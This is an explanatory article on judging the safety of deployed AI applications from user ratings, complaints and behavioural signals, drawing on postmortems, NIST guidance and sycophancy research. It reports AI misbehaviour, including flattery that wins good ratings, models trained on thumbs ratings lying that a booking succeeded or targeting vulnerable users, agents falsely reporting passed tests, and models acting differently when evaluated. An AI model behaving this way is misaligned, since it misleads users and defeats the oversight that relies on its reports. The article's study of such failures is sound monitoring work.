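# Using user feedback and usage data to judge whether a deployed AI application is working safely

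## What is being judged and what evidence everyday use leaves

An AI application is a product built around an AI model, such as a chat assistant, a question box on a shopping site, or an agent that edits code or books travel for someone. Everyday use leaves evidence of how the application behaves. Users rate answers, send complaints, correct mistakes and rephrase their questions, while the provider's servers record the time, language, device and software version. Providers, regulators and outside researchers examine this evidence to judge whether the application is working safely. This is one part of what engineers call post-deployment monitoring. Similar practices existed for medicine, vehicles and consumer products, where authorities collected reports of harm from everyday use long before language models were available to the public.

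### The application, not the model

"Application" here means everything that shapes what a person gets: the model, the provider's standing instructions to it, the interface, the connected tools and the servers. Faults can arise in the other parts even when the model has not changed.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has documented this twice. In April 2026, its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a month of complaints about its coding assistant to three product changes. Engineers had lowered the default amount of reasoning. Once a session had been idle for an hour, a bug in a memory-saving feature deleted the model's earlier reasoning at every turn. A new instruction to the model also limited the length of its answers, and the quality of the code fell. The programming interface that other developers use to reach the same models was unaffected, so tests run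 through it would not have revealed these faults. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) described faults in lower layers of the system, in the routing of requests between servers and in a compiler. In the worst hour, 16% of the requests for one model went to the wrong kind of server.

The people who use an application also affect how well it works. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what they would do about it. Some used one of three language models, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. Given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models named one in under 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group.

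The transcripts show where the difference arose. Users often left out symptoms (16 of 30 sampled conversations opened with only partial information), so the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about two thirds to three quarters of conversations. Users then chose from an average of 2.2 suggestions, of which about a third were correct, and did barely better than chance. The models in the trial (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are now old and the participants were acting out a scenario, so the exact percentages may not carry over to a current product. But the score for the model alone was a very poor guide to how well people did when using it.

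### Why tests before release cannot settle the matter

Bean and colleagues recommend testing the whole application, including the people who use it, before release. Such testing would catch many problems but would still leave gaps.

An AI application's outputs vary, so a passed test shows only that the answer was good that time. Two participants in the medical trial described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room. Anthropic reports that during the server faults of 2025, the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

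Testers can also only write the questions they think of. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) points out more generally that pre-release evaluations rest on assumptions about how people will behave and what they will use the system for. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) cites Microsoft's 2016 chatbot Tay as a case of uses that emerged only after release.

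Conditions also change after deployment. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, describes shifts in incoming data and novel situations as common in production. Providers also change the product themselves. The three changes to the coding assistant reached users within about six weeks, and after each one the earlier test results no longer quite matched the product in use.

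In both of Anthropic's cases, users noticed the problem first. The company's evaluations missed the 2025 degradation, partly because the model often recovers from isolated mistakes. In 2026, neither staff use nor internal tests at first reproduced what customers were describing. These are a company's accounts of its own failures, and they concern quality more than safety, but they are direct evidence that users can notice problems that tests miss. They also show a drawback of relying on users, because both times the early complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

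A model may also behave differently because it is being tested. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) note in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* that some models have detected evaluations, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in deployment.

### What NIST found about monitoring after release

NIST AI 800-4, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2026, defines post-deployment monitoring as any type of measurement, continuous or not, made after an AI system enters at least partial working operation. This includes tracking, evaluation and data collection. The definition covers the system and the components that interact with it directly, but excludes measures of society at large, such as how many firms have adopted AI.

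Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories, each with a guiding question:

- functionality: does the system continue to work as intended?
- operations: does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure?
- human factors: is it transparent to people, and are its outputs of high quality?
- security: is it secure against attacks and misuse?
- compliance: does it adhere to the relevant rules?
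- large-scale impacts: does it promote human flourishing?

The categories are based on 87 papers and three online workshops held in April and May 2025 (one with 33 federal experts, one with 26 outside experts, and one with 157 members of a NIST consortium). Two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme, and NIST staff sorted excerpts from the papers into the same classes. The main finding is that best practices, validated methods and even a common vocabulary are "nascent". Participants complained that it is often unclear what to measure, how to measure it, and how to respond to an unusual result.

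This catalogue of what practitioners say they lack does not test any method, and it covers literature only up to June 2025. Still, it places user feedback under human factors, which has the longest list of problems of the six categories, including poor understanding of what users intend, neglect of usage data and the burden of collecting feedback. More recent work gives little reason to think these problems have been solved. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) found no official standard for how a feedback tool should work.

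### Working normally and working safely

None of the six categories is called safety. The first one, whether the system works as intended, looks like the same thing and isn't.

In late August 2025 a misconfigured server caused Claude to put Thai or Chinese characters into some answers to English questions. That is a plain malfunction, and a stray Thai greeting in the middle of a paragraph injures nobody. (The same misconfiguration also produced syntax errors in code, which is less innocent if the code runs something important.)

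An invented application illustrates the opposite mismatch. It is a medicines-information assistant that answers typed or spoken questions from the public. Its designers built it to answer the question asked, using the official leaflet for the medicine named. A man with flu asks for the maximum daily dose of his paracetamol tablets and gets the right figure. An hour later he asks the same about a cold remedy, which also contains paracetamol, and again gets the right figure. He takes the maximum dose of both, and the combined amount of paracetamol can damage his liver.

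Every component worked and no error appeared in any log. He probably gave both answers a thumbs-up. Yet the second answer was a safety-related failure, meaning an output or action of the application that can contribute to harm. The definition deliberately does not require that anything broke or that the answer was false. A provider who monitors only error rates and satisfaction will notice the problem with the Thai characters but miss the one with the paracetamol.

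### Three kinds of evidence

Some of the evidence available to a provider is what users say. Explicit feedback is a judgement that someone deliberately gives, such as a rating or a comment. A report is more specific. It is a user's account of a particular bad experience, such as a complaint about one conversation, and it can be sent to the provider or a third party, or posted in public.

Users also leave evidence in what they do and type. Rephrasing a question, correcting the application and leaving halfway through are behavioural signals. An analyst uses them to infer a judgement that the user never stated. Users' messages can reveal more than any rating. For example, "I've had eight of these since lunch, is that bad?" is a warning sign whether or not the user saw any problem with the earlier answers.

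The last kind of evidence is the conditions of use: user group, language, input mode, device, place, software version and connected tools. A record that somebody spoke to the assistant on a phone does not indicate harm by itself. Combined with other evidence, such records show how much use there was, what the complaints have in common, and whether people are still within the tested scope, meaning the conditions for which the provider designed and tested the application.

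*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) sorts post-deployment information differently, into data on how products integrate a model, data on how people use those products, and data on impacts and incidents. Providers usually have the least data on impacts and incidents. For example, a hospital would record the liver injury but may not record that the patient had used a chat assistant.

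### The medicines assistant in numbers

Suppose the assistant handles 1,000,000 conversations a month, 10% of them by voice. Users make 5 complaints per 10,000 text conversations and 50 per 10,000 voice conversations.

| Input | Conversations a month | Complaints per 10,000 | Complaints a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 900,000 | 5 | 450 |
| Voice | 100,000 | 50 | 500 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 9.5 | 950 |

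The conversations column shows exposure, the amount of use in which a failure could have occurred. Voice draws complaints at ten times the rate of the other input, even though the two complaint counts, 450 and 500, are similar. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument about self-driving cars. The US road-safety regulator collects crash reports from manufacturers and operators, but a company whose cars drive more miles has more opportunities to crash, so a bare count mixes how the system behaves with how much it is used.

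Suppose also that the answer is harmful in 100 conversations a month. The base rate, the share of all conversations in which the failure occurs, is then 1 in 10,000. A trial of 1,000 conversations before release would have had about a 90% chance of containing no harmful answers.

In a real service, nobody would know the figure of 100. To establish it, a qualified person, perhaps a pharmacist, would have to read conversations, check the answers and record whether each one was harmful. Each such record is a verified label. Verified labels are scarce. Naveed and colleagues observe that correct answers are often unavailable while a system runs, and Rao and colleagues cite work that describes labels as delayed, costly or missing. Privacy protections can also limit checking. Anthropic's own controls restricted its engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, which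 slowed the 2025 investigation.

The example assumes the true number of harmful answers is known, to show how many of them complaints reveal. It also assumes that users report 2% of the harmful answers, a share called the reporting rate. This rate can be low for many reasons, the simplest being that a person who believes a wrong dose is correct has no reason to complain.

| | Complaint | No complaint | Total |
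|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer | 2 | 98 | 100 |
| No harmful answer | 948 | 998,952 | 999,900 |
| Total | 950 | 999,050 | 1,000,000 |

So about 2 of the 950 complaints concern a harmful answer. The 98 harmful answers that drew no complaint are missed cases. The other 948 complaints are false alarms only as signals of harm, and many may be fair complaints about slow replies or misheard words.

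An automatic detector that checks every conversation can still produce mostly false alarms when harmful answers are rare. Suppose 100 of a million conversations contain a harmful answer, and the detector catches 90 of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag 9,999 harmless conversations, and fewer than 1 in 100 of its flags will be correct.

The complaints are still useful for finding harmful answers. A reviewer who reads all 950 can expect to find two, and would have to read about 20,000 randomly chosen conversations to find as many, so harmful answers are some twenty times more common among the complaints than in general traffic. But the number of complaints is almost useless for measuring how much harm there is. If harmful answers doubled to 200 a month and the reporting rate stayed the same, total complaints would rise from 950 to 952.

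The high complaint rate for voice also doesn't show that voice is the more dangerous input. The table of complaints would look almost the same even if all 98 missed cases were in text conversations.

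## Ratings and comments from users

Because making a complaint takes effort, many applications also ask for quicker feedback, typically a thumbs-up or thumbs-down below each answer, sometimes with a box for comments. A popular application can collect thousands of these responses a month at almost no cost. How useful they are for judging safety depends on who gives them and what those people know at the time.

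### How an application collects a rating

Microsoft's guidelines for designing AI products list the usual feedback formats: a binary rating such as thumbs up or down, a scale such as five stars, a short questionnaire, or a free-text box. Microsoft advises designers to offer the rating for each separate output and to let users initiate the feedback. Most of the pitfalls it lists involve confusion. Users may not realise that they can give feedback, understand the options, or know which output they are rating.

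That last problem is hard to avoid in a chat. When the man with flu presses thumbs-up after his second question about paracetamol, he may be rating the second answer, the whole conversation, or just the speed of the reply. Voice applications also make feedback harder to give. Microsoft warns that giving feedback while driving can be dangerous, and someone talking to the medicines assistant from across the kitchen has no button within reach.

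A thumbs-up or thumbs-down on its own is almost useless a month later. SE-ML's *Collect and Incentivize User Feedback from Deployed Models*, part of a catalogue of engineering practices for machine learning, recommends storing it with the original input and output, any correction the user made, the time, the session context and, where available, an anonymised user segment. An engineer can then trace the rating to a particular version of the model. For a whole application, the provider also needs to record the version of the instructions, the interface and the connected tools. Grouping ratings by model version alone would have mixed answers from before and after each of Anthropic's three changes to its coding assistant.

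A rating can also affect how long the provider keeps a conversation. Anthropic keeps rated Claude conversations longer than ordinary ones. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) therefore had to use rated conversations to look back over a year of use, although these are not a typical sample.

Analysts usually summarize thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a positivity rate, the share that are thumbs-up. They can compute it for each language or topic, or use it to compare two versions in an A/B test, in which some users get the new version while the others keep the old one. Comments take more work, because a person or another model has to read and sort them.

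### Who answers

The positivity rate leaves out users who don't press a feedback button, which may be nearly all of them. Neither Microsoft nor SE-ML gives a typical response rate, but SE-ML warns that users often ignore feedback buttons and tells teams to measure participation themselves. OpenAI said in spring 2025 that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, but not how many had ever rated an answer. Without that number, outsiders have little basis for judging whom the ratings represent.

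Users who leave ratings are probably not typical. Microsoft warns of reporting bias, in which users with moderate views stay silent and the ratings come mainly from users who are pleased or annoyed.

Suppose the medicines assistant has a million conversations a month, of which 900,000 satisfy the user and 100,000 don't. Suppose also that 1% of satisfied users and 5% of dissatisfied users rate the conversation, always honestly. The provider receives 9,000 thumbs-up and 5,000 thumbs-down, a positivity rate of 64%, although users were satisfied with 90% of conversations. If a designer then makes the thumbs-up button bigger and 2% of satisfied users press it instead of 1%, the positivity rate rises to 78% even though the assistant's answers haven't changed.

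Users also rarely rate the answers that matter most. In this example, they rate 1.4% of conversations. If they rated harmful answers equally often, the 100 harmful answers in a month would receive only one or two of the 14,000 ratings, and those might not be thumbs-down.

Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 for signs that the model might be distorting a user's beliefs, moral judgements or actions. Such signs became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The rise roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but it took several months, which doesn't fit a single change very well. The raters may also have changed. As models get better at basic tasks, fewer people have a plain failure to complain about, so troubling conversations can make up a larger share of the rated ones even if they are no more common overall.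 Sharma and colleagues could not separate these explanations.

### What a rating measures

Even if every user rated every response, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down would show only how satisfied they were when they gave it, given what they knew then. Such ratings are useful for finding slow replies and misheard words, but much less useful for finding harm.

Users who can't recognise a wrong dose won't give the answer a low rating or complain about it. With agents, users may not see the action they are rating. If a coding agent falsely reports that all the tests passed, a user who never runs them has no reason to object.

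Users can also rate a response before it has done any harm. The man with flu gives his thumbs-up before he has taken the second medicine or felt any effect on his liver. Some harm falls on people who can't rate the response, such as a woman whose brother used the assistant to write her a cruel message.

Ratings can also miss harm that the user enjoys. People like to hear that they are right, so a model can earn good ratings through sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user. A provider that relies on thumbs-up ratings may count the flattery as evidence of a good product.

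### Ratings compared with other judgements of harm

The most direct tests of user ratings also concern sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first measured how common sycophancy is. They collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly, keeping only posts where the forum had judged that they did. On average, the eleven language models tested sided with the writer in 51% of these cases.

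They then ran two experiments. In the first, 804 people imagined they had written such a post and read an AI response that either backed them or told them they were in the wrong. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the user's conduct as justified for some participants and as unjustified for the rest. Participants in both experiments then rated the response and answered questions about the conflict.

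| People who got the flattering version, compared with the critical one | Imagined quarrel | Own quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rating of the response's quality | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Intention to use the model again | 13% higher | 13% higher |

A provider that chose between these two versions by their ratings would have picked the one that left people less willing to apologise. Participants didn't seem to notice the flattery, since they described the flattering model as objective or fair about as often as the critical one.

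However, neither experiment had a neutral version. In the live chats, the researchers instructed the critical model to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", and people may dislike being scolded. The results show that people prefer agreement to criticism, which is a weaker finding than a preference for flattery over balanced advice. Rated quality differed by only about half a point on a seven-point scale, and the researchers measured what people intended to do about the quarrel, not what they later did.

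A later version of the study appeared in *Science* in March 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that the study had 2,400 participants and that the models affirmed users 49% more than humans did. According to Stanford (2026), the models often affirmed users' choices even when the users described harmful or illegal behaviour.

Sharma and colleagues could check the pattern against thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ordinary use. A small Claude model first screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical work. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded the rest for three problems, each on a four-level scale from none to severe. The problems were distortion of reality, such as the AI confirming that the government is plotting against the user; distortion of value judgements, where the user hands moral questions over to the AI; and distortion of action,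 where the AI scripts personal decisions that the user carries out word for word.

Severe cases are rare. The most common severe problem, distortion of reality, appeared in 0.076% of 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025. But among rated conversations, those with moderate or severe problems received positive ratings more often than average. This was true of all three problems and consistent across topics.

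The grading measured only the potential for harm, so Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened. Conversations in which users had visibly adopted a false belief still got better ratings than average, but ratings were well below average when the model had distorted users' actions or value judgements. The low ratings probably reflect regret, since some users had sent a message the model wrote for them and then told it things like "it wasn't me". Most users who had adopted false beliefs still held them, so they probably had less to regret.

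So thumbs can register harm once the user has recognised it. (This is partly circular, because the grader treated expressions of regret as a sign of harm, and a person who has just expressed regret is unlikely to press thumbs-up.)

The study's independent judge was another Claude model. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. We also don't know how the same users would have rated a more careful answer, because each conversation happened only once. Cheng and colleagues ran a randomised study, but in an artificial setting. The two studies make up for some of each other's weaknesses, and both suggest that people give good ratings to some conversations that are bad for them. But both are mostly about validation and personal advice, so they are weak evidence on how people rate an answer that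 gives the wrong dose of a medicine.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. Most of what is known about the causes comes from two OpenAI posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025.

OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users to help train the April update. In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses to a prompt, the developer's system scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI's scores combine several reward signals, which reflect questions such as whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs ratings. It also included changes involving memory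 and fresher data.

Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs ratings probably amplified the shift. OpenAI did not publish results for the same update without the thumbs signal, so exactly how much the ratings contributed is unknown. It is also unclear how new the practice was. In its first account, OpenAI describes using thumbs ratings to teach its models generally, while in the second it presents the additional signal as part of this update. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, believed this was the first time and called including thumbs-up data at all "risky".

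OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style. None of them explicitly named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests required for release measured it.

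OpenAI had to weigh experts' vague unease against favorable user data. It relied on the user data, and later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes users complaining online that the model was annoying and, more worryingly, that it encouraged people to stop taking their medication and validated conspiracy theories. Some also tested it with absurd or dangerous prompts and posted the replies. OpenAI spent the weekend watching early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

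Dai and colleagues argue that OpenAI noticed the problem because enough people posted about it, and that a subtler fault might never have attracted that much attention.

Users had therefore supplied the evidence for both releasing the update and withdrawing it. Some of the difference is probably because far more people used the model after release, but the form of the feedback mattered too. A positivity rate can show only that most people are pleased. A single complaint that a chatbot has encouraged somebody to stop taking medication is alarming however many other users are happy, and the provider can see from it exactly what to investigate.

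OpenAI changed its release process afterwards. It promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as possible reasons to block a launch, even when they are hard to quantify and the A/B tests look good. It began adding tests for sycophancy to its release checks and said it would give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned to offer volunteers an early trial in some cases, and to announce even small updates along with their known limitations. In the first account, it said it would change how it collects and uses feedback, giving heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help with harm that people come to regret, but would do little about false beliefs that they remain happy to hold.

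### What happens when the application learns from its ratings

The A/B test had a more basic weakness, because OpenAI's A/B tests use aggregate measures that include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had already been trained on such ratings. A good score was therefore partly a sign that the training had worked, and couldn't independently show whether earning more thumbs-ups had made the model better.

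User ratings can become less reliable once a model is trained on them, which is a general problem with using a measure as a target. People give a thumbs-up to good answers, but also to agreement, confidence and good news. Before training, answers that earn more thumbs-ups may well be better on average. Training then reinforces whatever raises the score, and a model may learn to sound reassuring more easily than it learns to be right.

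Suppose people ask the medicines assistant whether they can take two particular medicines together, and the correct answer is no. Users give a thumbs-up to 70% of the answers that correctly warn them and to 80% of the answers that wrongly reassure them. At first the assistant gives the dangerous, reassuring answer 10% of the time, and its positivity rate on these questions is 71%. After training on thumbs, it gives that answer 60% of the time, six times as often as before, but its positivity rate rises to 76%, which appears on the provider's chart as an improvement.

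In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) produced effects of this kind in simulations. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training, talk to users played by other language models. The simulated users gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, and the researchers trained the model on them, repeating the cycle until the ratings stopped rising. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

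In one setting, the user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that only the model could see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model reported the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the user really wanted to travel in such bad weather.

In another setting, modelled on therapy, some users gave good ratings when the model encouraged a harmful wish such as returning to drugs. Williams and colleagues reduced these users to 2% of the total and gave the other 98% better judgement. The model learned to tell the two groups apart from background information about each user, and encouraged harmful behaviour only in the vulnerable 2%. An average rating would not have revealed this, because nearly everyone was getting a well-behaved assistant. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also showed no difference from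 the original model.

The researchers also tried two remedies. Mixing conventional safety data into the training data helped little, even when it made up three quarters of the total. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the lies, but the trained model began talking users out of booking, which is harder to catch.

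These experiments show that such behaviour can arise, but they don't measure how often it does. The users were simulated, the models were small by today's standards (the largest had 27 billion parameters), and Williams and colleagues call one of their own settings unrealistic. They argue, though, that the targeting result needs only a small minority of real users to rate this way, which is hard to rule out. They also point to a study from the same period by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the people judging them on factual and coding questions.

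Sharma and colleagues found a milder effect in 2026 when they tested a preference model, a program that scores answers for training by predicting which ones people will prefer. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out answers that distort a user's beliefs or take over their decisions, and sampled 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then used the preference model to pick the best answer from larger and larger sets. The share of problematic answers changed little as the sets grew. This preference model had learned to favour answers that were helpful, honest and harmless, which is a broader aim than pleasing users. So training on human preferences doesn't have to make these problems worse.

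### Keeping ratings useful as evidence

Ratings still have some use. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so the conversation behind it is worth reading. A thumbs-up is much weaker evidence that nothing went wrong.

A provider that wants to use ratings as evidence of safety has to keep some of them out of training. The usual engineering advice is different, though it may be sensible for improving a product. SE-ML holds that feedback has limited value unless it is used to improve the model, and Microsoft recommends using it both to evaluate a system and to train it.

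A provider that trains a model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings has to ask users a different question to evaluate it. The provider has to keep the answers out of training and, as far as possible, out of the choice of which version to launch, since picking the version with the best ratings is itself a mild form of training on them. Setting aside a random tenth of the thumbs ratings, as a machine-learning team would set aside test data, is not enough. It guards against the model memorising quirks of particular ratings, but a model that has learned to please users in general will also please the people in that tenth.

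The reserved question should be about something the user can observe. Users of the medicines assistant can report whether it asked what else they were taking, even though they can't say whether its answer was safe. Suppose the provider asks them this in all 8,000 monthly conversations about taking two medicines together, and 2,000 users reply, 1,500 with yes and 500 with no.

A pharmacist then reads 400 conversations from each group and finds harmful answers in 12 of the "no" group and 2 of the "yes" group. A "no" is now useful because the provider knows roughly how often it goes with a harmful answer. Reading 400 of the 2,000 conversations at random would have turned up only four or five harmful answers.

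The pharmacist should also read some of the 6,000 conversations where the user didn't reply, because the people most at risk may be among them. Microsoft similarly advises providers who find reporting bias to add other sources of data. The check also needs repeating after each update. If a developer adds a standard question about other medicines to every conversation, nearly everybody will answer yes, whether or not the assistant makes sensible use of what they tell it.

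## What users' messages and behaviour reveal

Most users never rate an answer. Henley (2024), in *Evaluating your AI models in the wild*, puts the share who use the feedback controls below 10%. Behavioural signals, meaning what users do after reading an answer, cover far more of the traffic but are easy to misread.

Henley's team at Microsoft found that early users of a new AI feature were invoking it repeatedly because the first attempt hadn't been good enough. The repeated use had looked like success until more detailed logs showed people accepting each suggestion and immediately undoing it.

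### Harmless explanations

Each of the common signals can point to a failure, and each also has an innocent explanation.

| What the user does | Possible failure | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrases the question | The answer was wrong or missed the point | The user has thought of a better question |
| Regenerates the answer | The first answer was unusable | The user wants two versions to choose from |
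| Corrects the application | It misheard a dose | The user is adding a fact it couldn't have known |
| Leaves halfway | The user gave up | The user already has the answer |
| Overrides the advice | The advice was dangerous | The user's doctor has advised something else |
| Interrupts an agent | It was about to delete the wrong files | The user has changed their mind |
| Asks for a human | It couldn't deal with an urgent problem | The user prefers talking to people |

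The absence of these signals is ambiguous too, since the man with flu would have left without a word of complaint.

Interruptions are the best documented of these signals. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, by their apparent reason. In 32% of cases the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. But 7% of interruptions came from people who already had enough help, another 7% from people who wanted to take the next step themselves, and 5% from people who had changed their requirements. So at least a fifth or so had nothing to do with a fault, and the largest category mixes real mistakes with facts that the agent had no way of knowing. (Privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from reading the conversations to check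 Claude's sorting.)

The rate of interruptions also depends on who is using the agent. Users with about 10 sessions interrupted in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%. Anthropic's explanation is that newcomers tend to approve each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when they need to. If each group accounts for half of all turns, the overall rate is 7%. If new users then raise the newcomers' share to three quarters, the rate drops to 6%, which looks like an improvement even though the agent hasn't changed.

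### Checking the signals against human judgement

Corrections can serve as evidence only if a person or program can recognise them reliably. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), a project that simulates users of coding agents, sets out rules for this. A message counts as pushback if the user corrects the agent, rejects its work, stops it, or changes direction because of what it did. Answering the agent's question, giving it the next step, or adding information it couldn't have had doesn't count. The judge has to consider what the agent had just done as well as the tone of the message. "No, the blue one" is a correction if the agent has made the button red, but an answer if the agent has just asked whether the user wants red.

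Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, tested how well a language model could find feedback in users' messages. They first labelled every user message after the opening one in 109 real conversations, looking for praise, rephrasing, corrections and requests for clarification. Two of them labelled about half the conversations separately and agreed fairly well on which messages contained feedback, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.70 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). They then gave the task to GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is now old. Only 61% of the messages it marked as feedback were feedback, and it found 36% of all the feedback.

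Liu and colleagues also found that praise can be misleading. One of their two sources was a site where people compare models, and many of the prompts there that led to praise were attempts at jailbreaking, which means getting a model to ignore its safety limits. The users were encouraging the model to continue. A detector that treats "great, thank you" as a good sign would therefore rate some of the worst answers as good.

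A stronger model and a second check give much better results. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to search 20,574 coding sessions for places where the developer had pushed back. The model read each session as a whole, because an objection in the eighth message may make sense only given an instruction in the third. It returned 29,896 episodes. The same model then checked whether the quoted evidence supported each claim, and rejected nearly half of them. In the first pass, it had often flagged behaviour that it classed as a fault but the developer hadn't complained about, or blamed the agent for things that couldn't be established from the log.

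Two experts then read 200 of the surviving episodes and judged about 93% to be genuine. In 30 sessions that they checked for omissions, the model had found most of the episodes. A program can therefore find visible pushback quite reliably, but it is much worse at judging how serious the problem was. The model matched the experts' agreed label for the severity of the damage in only 64% of cases, and the experts themselves had agreed with each other in only 71%. This is a problem for safety teams because about 90% of the episodes wasted the developer's time or reduced their trust without doing irreversible damage, and the teams most need to find the rest.

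The method also covers only what developers typed, so it misses people who discard the agent's code or fix it by hand without complaining. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, addresses this by tracing which of the agent's code ends up in the user's saved work. It reports that about 60% does, but Tang and colleagues cite 44% from the same project, so the exact number should be treated with some caution. Discarded code isn't always bad, since people also throw away experiments.

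Providers have reason to be careful about letting strong models decide whether a user's correction is right, even if those models can recognise that it is a correction. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in good answers, for example by cutting the condition from a database command so that it would delete every account instead of only the inactive ones. A model then revised each answer, with or without simulated user feedback. The larger of two models fixed the planted error 95.6% of the time with feedback and 86.3% without. The smaller one fixed it 77.9% of the time with feedback and 42.7% without.

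Another, stronger model then compared the two revisions. Among the larger model's revisions, when only the one made with feedback had fixed the error, the judge preferred it just 54.6% of the time. The equivalent figure on real conversations was 34%, but I would put little weight on it because human checks agreed only weakly with the automatic test of whether a real problem had been fixed (a kappa of 0.24, against 0.81 for the planted errors). The planted errors are better evidence, but the program that planted each one also wrote the feedback on it, while real users are sometimes wrong.

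Many real corrections also concern one person's wishes. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan hasn't found a fault. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model sort real feedback this way, and it judged that just under half applied to everyone asking the same question. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of the verdicts they checked. Such sorting is useful, but asking a model which corrections are true and discarding the rest could lose the ones that matter most. If a user of the medicines assistant writes "my pharmacist told me never to mix those", and an AI judge finds no error in the original answer, a person should look at it.

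### How a provider reads a million conversations

No pharmacist can read a million conversations a month, so the provider of the medicines assistant has to use programs to analyse them and have people read only a small number.

Reviewers start with a random sample of conversations if they want to estimate how common a problem is, or with a sample of conversations where users objected if they want to find examples.

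A model then classifies each conversation by answering fixed questions about it, such as whether the user mentioned a second medicine and whether the reply took it into account. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that Claude will find a fault in every conversation if the question requires one, and advises including an option such as "nothing notable".

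With fixed questions, the provider finds only the problems somebody thought of, so it can also group conversations by similarity. The model writes a short summary of each conversation, and a program converts each summary into a list of numbers, with similar summaries getting similar numbers. A standard method called k-means then sorts the conversations into a chosen number of clusters, and the model describes each cluster. A cluster of people asking about cold remedies while already taking paracetamol might be the first sign of the flu problem.

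Cluster sizes are poor measurements. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and each conversation goes into only one cluster, although about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover several topics. The cluster descriptions also tend to give the worst interpretation of the conversations, partly because Anthropic instructs the model to name harmful behaviour clearly. For example, a correct answer given without hedging can end up in a cluster labelled "overconfidence". Anthropic recommends counting with fixed categories and using clusters to see what is inside each category.

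Finally, people read some of the conversations, including some that the programs didn't flag. Rao and colleagues list how to balance automated and human-validated monitoring among the field's open questions. Cost is one obstacle to human review. Another is that users of a medicines assistant may not want a stranger reading about their illnesses.

### Clio and the cost of privacy

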